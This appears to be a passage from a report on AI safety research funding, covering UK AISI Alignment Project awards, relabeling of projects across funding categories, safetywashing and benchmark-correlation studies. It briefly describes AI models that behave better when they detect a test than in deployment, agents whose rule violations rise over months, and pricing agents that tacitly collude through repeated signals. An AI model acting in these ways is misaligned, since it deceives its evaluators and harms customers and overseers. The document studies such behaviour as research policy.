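The institute or the winners' institutions have described at least ten of the projects in some detail. Three appear in the institute's announcement, and Brooks describes four Canadian ones, presumably among the 60. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen announced another, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names two more.

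| Leads | Subject | Main tools | Connection with long deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Machine learning | None stated |
| Bergemann, Morris | Incentives, information and memory | Economics | Behaviour over time |
| Silverstein, Ganguli | Making training more predictable | Optimisation | None stated |
| Jin | Guarantees for interacting agents | Game theory | None stated |
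| Kong | Correcting models after deployment | Statistics | Behaviour over time |
| Kahn | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Physics | None stated |
| Jiang | Very low failure rates | Statistics | Rare failures |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping | Models that notice they are being tested | Evaluation, interpretability | Testing compared with deployment |
| Van Roy | How training produces misaligned systems | Mathematical modelling | None stated |
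| Duchi, Johari, Van Roy | Data that reflect honest human preferences | Unclear | None stated |

Two of the ten projects, one by Bergemann and Morris and one by Kong, study how behaviour changes over time. Neither looks like an ordinary evaluation stretched over longer tasks, but neither description mentions watching a working agent for months, so they may contribute theory or methods rather than direct evidence about the effects of duration. The ten projects were chosen for publicity, so they are not a fair sample, and the share among all 60 could be quite different. Applying the same question to the institute's full list of awardees would give the actual share.

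Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect what people do. Part of their project concerns "memory design", which is possible because a developer can make an AI system forget, as an employer can't with an employee. If an agent breaks the rules in 0.1% of tasks in its first week and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each week, the average over a year is 2.65%. If the developer erases the memory every four weeks, the average falls to 0.25%, but the agent also forgets everything useful it has learned about its customers. An economist would ask how often to erase, who should decide, and whether users would behave differently if they knew about the erasures. The other part models how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time, which is one way the refund agent could have drifted.

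Linglong Kong's project is about repairing a deployed model by training it further on a small number of corrections. He wants to establish whether developers can trust such repairs as a safety mechanism or need something more fundamental. Brooks introduces the project by claiming that systems "often develop" misalignment after deployment. The claim needs evidence, because a model with fixed weights and no memory can't develop misalignment, and a fault that operators first notice in the third month may have been there from the start. Kong's question is still worth answering, because a developer has to correct the model whether the fault is new or old.

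In a project in Tübingen, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping study models that behave differently during an evaluation than in deployment. The project doesn't depend on how long a deployment lasts, because such a model could misbehave in its first minute of real use, but it is easy to mistake for long-deployment research. The problem also affects anyone who simulates six months of work in a few days, because a model that recognises the simulation may behave better in it.

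This project is also the closest of the ten to established safety research. The three leads already run AI safety groups, and they promise benchmarks, methods for examining a model's internal activity, and ways to change its behaviour. They accurately describe the work as alignment research. Their earlier papers might show that much of it continues what they were already doing, but they had no reason to hide that under this call.

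The same was true of an older general call. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $16.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, grouped by research direction, with interpretability listed first. Applicants who studied interpretability could say so. One of them, Surya Ganguli, is also an Alignment Project winner, now with a project on predictable training. He and Eva Silverstein will run a larger-scale test of a training method that Silverstein developed with a colleague. They hope to learn whether it can steer a model towards safer solutions, and will also check whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. Reviewers of the 2026 multi-agent call would probably have asked which of those aims came first.

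### Naming a problem instead of a category

Unlike the systemic call, the Alignment Project addressed outsiders by discipline. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the subject into questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own, so an economist can find something she recognises without first working out what "alignment" covers. OpenAI, which contributed about a fifth of the money, also wanted outsiders. Its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* asks for "uncorrelated" work, presumably meaning approaches that won't all fail for the same reason.

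Developers train models on human judgements, but the judges get tired, have biases and miss things. In *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI asks how to design a process that limits the resulting errors. A psychologist who has studied biased judgement for twenty years could answer with methods she already knows. Like an economist who already studies bank failures, she would barely have to change direction.

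It is also harder to relabel existing work to fit a specific question. A robustness team can call its customer-service test "systemic", but it can't easily claim that the test reduces errors by human judges. Specific questions don't fully prevent relabeling, because the institute also welcomed projects on unlisted problems if they addressed the overall goals.

This approach should mainly produce imported projects. The psychologist could even repeat an old experiment with chatbot answers in place of essays. Paying researchers to learn a new subject might lead to more new projects, but the AI Security Institute excluded training costs from this call on the grounds that teams should already have the skills they need. It did so even though it hoped to attract researchers who had never considered the topic. The call also favoured existing teams by requiring projects to start within two weeks of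 the funding decision, which someone at a webinar for applicants said left no time to recruit.

The available results don't show that naming problems worked better than naming a category. At least five of the ten projects rely mainly on economics, game theory, statistics or physics, and about half of the 20 systemic grants were probably imported as well. Competition was similar, with about 13 applications per award for the Alignment Project and 15 for the systemic grants. But the two calls differed in subject, year and grant size, so even a large difference between their portfolios would have been hard to attribute to the wording.

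The general call also funded work that would have fit a narrower category. Zhijing Jin won her grant, for a project on guarantees for situations in which several agents work together, before the 2026 multi-agent call existed. Good research on long deployments could presumably win funding the same way, but a general call gives nobody a particular reason to propose it.

A funder could state the problem in the call: "An agent has worked for six months. How can its operator tell whether it still follows the rules it followed on the first day?" Engineers who study how machines wear out and statisticians who watch for side effects after a drug goes on sale would recognise that question. They might not realise that "long-deployment safety" has anything to do with their work.

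The government had announced a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026, but UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants, and could use one of them to test the wording. It could send the question to a randomly chosen half of a list of university departments and the category name to the other half, then compare how many proposals each version attracted and how far they departed from the applicants' earlier papers.

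## When relabeling does harm and when reuse is justified

A relabeled project can be good research and still do harm, because people who see it on a list of grants may think somebody is studying a subject it doesn't address. Reusing an old method is a separate matter. Some old methods work well on the new questions, and a funder who required every project to use a new method would exclude them.

### How a list of grants can mislead

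The argument against relabeling is that people treat a funding category's portfolio as evidence that researchers are covering its subject, but a relabeled project adds to the portfolio without testing the category's premise. Funders and people who write safety cases therefore believe that a research gap is closing when it isn't.

Suppose a foundation considers a subject neglected until 15 teams are working on it. It counts 18 funded projects labeled as work on failures between agents and moves its money elsewhere. But 11 of the 18 test a single agent, so only seven teams are working on the subject, less than half the foundation's target.

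This account plausibly describes how funders read portfolios, since they often choose subjects based on what others already fund. It is less plausible for people who write safety cases, who need results rather than titles. Anyone who opens the customer-service team's paper will see that it involves one agent, but a minister or a foundation's board is more likely to see only the list.

Extended projects test the premise, because their question arises only within the category. The emergency-care project described earlier is an example. Imported projects usually test it too, though some don't. Even a relabeled project can test it, if the team was already studying failures between agents before any funding call existed. The harm therefore comes from a mismatch between the label and the evidence, and continuity with earlier work is only a reason to look for one.

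A funder can remove much of this harm without rejecting anyone. If the retitled customer-service test was the best proposal, the funder could pay for it and list it as robustness research, which would correct the count. Another applicant would still have lost the money, and how much that matters depends on how good their project was.

### What people mean by safetywashing

Critics coined "safetywashing" by analogy with "greenwashing", which means exaggerating what a company does for the environment. A hotel that asks guests to reuse towels to save the planet also saves on laundry. Similarly, an AI company might publicize its safety team while giving the team little power over its products.

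In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. For example, a company trains a larger model, which scores higher on a truthfulness test because it knows more, and the company announces progress on safety.

Relabeling between funding categories differs from both practices because it presents one kind of safety work as another. The customer-service test is wrongly described, but it is real safety research, so it isn't safetywashing under the definition given at the start. Critics sometimes apply the word to such cases anyway. Some have accused companies of saying "safety" when they mean making chatbots less offensive, and others have replied that a less offensive chatbot is safer.

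Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: readers assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. The last is closest to relabeling, although it concerns researchers whose advances are mainly in capabilities. It is a conjecture, because the paper contains no data on grant applications.

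Researchers disagree online about whether safetywashing has to be deliberate. Some think it does, which would make "accidental safetywashing" a contradiction in terms. Others answer that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming either, and that people whose employer benefits from a conclusion often reach it sincerely. Ren and colleagues don't require intent, writing that the vagueness of "AI safety" lets people present capability gains as safety gains "intentionally or not".

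An applicant's intent makes no difference to someone reading a portfolio, since the gap is the same size either way, but it does affect the remedy. A clearer call for proposals helps a sincere applicant but also shows a cynical one which words to use. Accusing a researcher of bad faith also pushes her to defend her private motives, when the useful evidence is her test setting, which anyone can inspect.

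### A test for capability in disguise

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as medicine and mathematics. They then calculated the weighted combination along which the models differed most, which captured 71% of the variation. They used it to give each model a capability score, such as 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

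They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on truthfulness. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

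For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
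| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, chemical security | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81% |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

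The choice of measure could decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation with accuracy was 20%. When they used the Brier score, a popular alternative, it was 95.5%. For example, a model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

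A safety benchmark may still be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. A braking test still measures brakes, even if expensive cars do better on it. Ren and colleagues argue more convincingly that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers can do more good on problems that will remain or get worse.

This test can't detect relabeling between safety categories, because it uses only the scores. If the customer-service team renames its test "multi-agent resilience", every model keeps its score and the correlation with capability stays the same. The paper's three jailbreak tests had correlations between −28% and −43%, so a test of resistance to hostile instructions could easily pass as distinct from capability under either name.

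### What later studies found about safety labels

Later researchers have compared safety benchmarks with each other as well as with capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. They tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks usually did, but benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently.

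They also devised a "relabeling statistic". For a given benchmark, they take its average correlation with the benchmarks under a rival label, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtract its average correlation with those under its own label. A positive result means the rival label fits better. For accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, the statistic was +0.15 in favour of reasoning. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model might answer "John" out of prejudice or because it reasons badly.

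A funder could try this on a benchmark from a multi-agent grant. If its average correlation were 0.7 with single-agent robustness tests and 0.3 with other multi-agent tests, the statistic would be +0.4, and the project would deserve a closer read. But the comparison requires a set of multi-agent benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues included only tests in which a model answers once. They also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, so two tests could rank models similarly just because both use a language model as the judge. Many funded projects, such as training for trade unionists, don't produce a benchmark.

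The label "agent safety" also covers tests that are not interchangeable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks and found that the three with enough data ranked the same 18 models differently. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B completed less of the harmful work than any other model. On another, which asks models to judge records of what agents did, it recognised 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. The two benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can both be accurate. But a funder who counted them as two measurements of one property would overestimate what researchers know about it.

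Wang and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about tests based on correlation. On the record-judging benchmark, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks was strong with seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but disappeared with 18 (+0.02).

Counts of benchmarks can mislead people in much the same way as counts of grants. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, while just two look for entirely unforeseen ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes agent benchmarks as broad in the risks they cover but methodologically immature, and 34 of the 40 it classifies run in a sandbox.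 Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state which risks they leave out, which only about a third do. Funders could similarly ask grant winners for one sentence on what their project will not show, which would make a portfolio much harder to misread.

### Why old methods are worth reusing

Safety methods often transfer from one kind of system to another. Ren and colleagues found that the two calibration measures behaved almost the same way in image models as in language models. Attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find its weak points also had similar results in both. They concluded that research on one kind of model can help us understand another.

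Desai and colleagues themselves reused a method, comparing labels with an adapted version of a framework that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959 for checking whether psychological tests measure what they are meant to measure. This reuse is one of the study's best features, but a reviewer who credited only new methods would have marked the study down for it.

Reusing a test also lets a team compare results over time. Suppose the customer-service team found that agents obeyed 12% of hostile instructions in the first year, 8% in the second and 5% in the third. If a funder makes the team replace the test in the fourth year, it won't be able to tell whether the improvement continued. This is a good reason to keep funding the test, but it doesn't justify calling the test multi-agent research.

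New tools also have undiscovered faults. Wang and colleagues showed that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score better on the record-judging benchmark's headline measure than five of the 21 real models with valid results. Statisticians already knew the measure had this weakness, but somebody still had to check how it affected this benchmark. A funder who rewards a new benchmark over an established one should also pay for a new round of such checks.

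Even a loosely applied label can help a field form. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult as experts. If a funding call for multi-agent research supports a game theorist and a robustness team to do their usual work, the two may meet and design something that neither would have attempted alone. But a funder could claim this benefit for almost any portfolio, so it should probably count only after joint projects appear.

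### Two questions about a market

Suppose two online shops let AI agents set the price of the same kettle. A researcher wants to know where the price will settle, which is a question about two agents. She can answer it by testing one. She tells the agent what its rival charges and records the price it sets in response. It charges £15 when the rival charges £10, £20 when the rival charges £20, and £25 when the rival charges £30. The agent is following the rule

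price = 10 + 0.5 × rival's price

Two copies of this agent will settle at £20, the only price at which the rule matches the rival's price. More generally, if the rule is a + b × rival's price, with b between 0 and 1, two copies settle at a / (1 − b).

The developer then updates the model, and the rule becomes 10 + 0.9 × rival's price. Two copies of the agent will now settle at 10 / (1 − 0.9), or £100, even though one agent facing a rival that charges £10 raises its price only from £15 to £19. The researcher has found a failure of the whole market by changing one agent's input and recording what it does, which is an ordinary robustness method. She should still run a few real pairs to check the prediction.

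The method works because each agent responds only to its rival's current price. Suppose the agents can also remember past weeks and send each other messages. The researcher tests one agent by writing to it, "Let's both charge £50", and it refuses every time. In the real market, one agent happens to mention on a Thursday that its stock is low, and the other raises its price on Friday. After several weeks of this, the remark works as a signal to raise prices, although neither agent has proposed anything.

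A scripted partner can't reproduce that, because the remark's meaning depends on how both agents have responded to it so far. The researcher also can't try every possible script, since 20 possible messages per turn allow about 10 trillion different conversations over ten turns. She has to run the two agents together. Yu and colleagues mention herding, in which agents copy each other, and the amplification of bias as other problems that arise only through interaction.

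A reviewer could therefore ask whether a fixed script can stand in for what the proposal leaves out. If it can, a single-agent method may be the cheapest way to answer a multi-agent question. The same check applies when a test of a medical assistant uses a script in place of nurses, or when a one-day test replaces six months with customers.

### Defining a category by its aim

Funders also have to decide how to describe a category. On the broader question of what counts as AI safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to the field exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophic risks from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

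Part of the argument for the broad definition compares three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but first excludes projects about lesser harms, and the third first excludes projects that don't use engineering methods. Those restrictions can remove some of the most useful projects, so the unrestricted community should prevent more harm. The broad definition still excludes some work, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI or on justice for people AI has already harmed.

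Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe something close to relabeling. Two papers could report similar experiments on present-day models, but only one might present them as relevant to future systems. That paper also assumes that lessons from today's models will carry over. The assumption may be right, but it is independent of what the experiments contribute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect it to be spelled out mainly by researchers who already think AI safety is about catastrophe, so favouring such papers amounts to gatekeeping. They want funders to be open to research that isn't framed in terms of catastrophic risk.

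By the same reasoning, funders should name the harm they want to reduce and let applicants choose the method. A robustness team could then explain what its test contributes without presenting itself as a game theory group. But sharing the funder's aim is not enough. The leader of the customer-service team may sincerely want to make markets of agents safer, and her test would still provide no evidence about markets. Funders must therefore also ask applicants which result would show that the harm had become more or less likely.

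Taken strictly, the argument would count against reserving money for any category, because every reservation excludes some good projects. But it depends on the community being able to estimate fairly well how much harm each project will prevent. If reviewers overrate familiar research because they understand it better, reserved money can correct the error. A project's value also depends on what research already exists. The hundredth study of hostile emails may add less than the third study of agent markets, even if it is better designed. Funders can therefore reserve money for a neglected subject and still judge projects on their merits, but only if the money goes to research on that subject.

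### Criticism of what funders paid for

Ren and colleagues name no funder and count no grants in their remark about grant applications, so funders have nothing specific to answer. An online dispute about an AI company's research fellowship was more concrete. Some participants worried that the company's interests had skewed the research, and a defender replied that at least four of the six projects were aimed at safety. People can check that count project by project, unlike a general suspicion about a company. But the count only separates safety work from other work, so it doesn't show whether any project addressed a different safety question from the one on its label.

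A charge of relabeling is about whether a particular project does the work its funding category describes. Funders have defended the scope of their calls for proposals, for example by saying that other sources already fund single-agent research, but that doesn't answer the charge.

To make that charge fairly, a critic would have to name the project, the earlier paper it repeats, and the premise it leaves untested. The public titles of most of the British systemic grants don't give enough information to do this. If the customer-service test had won a multi-agent grant, a critic could point to the team's earlier paper, which used the same emails. The funder could answer by publishing the results from any part of the project that used a second agent.
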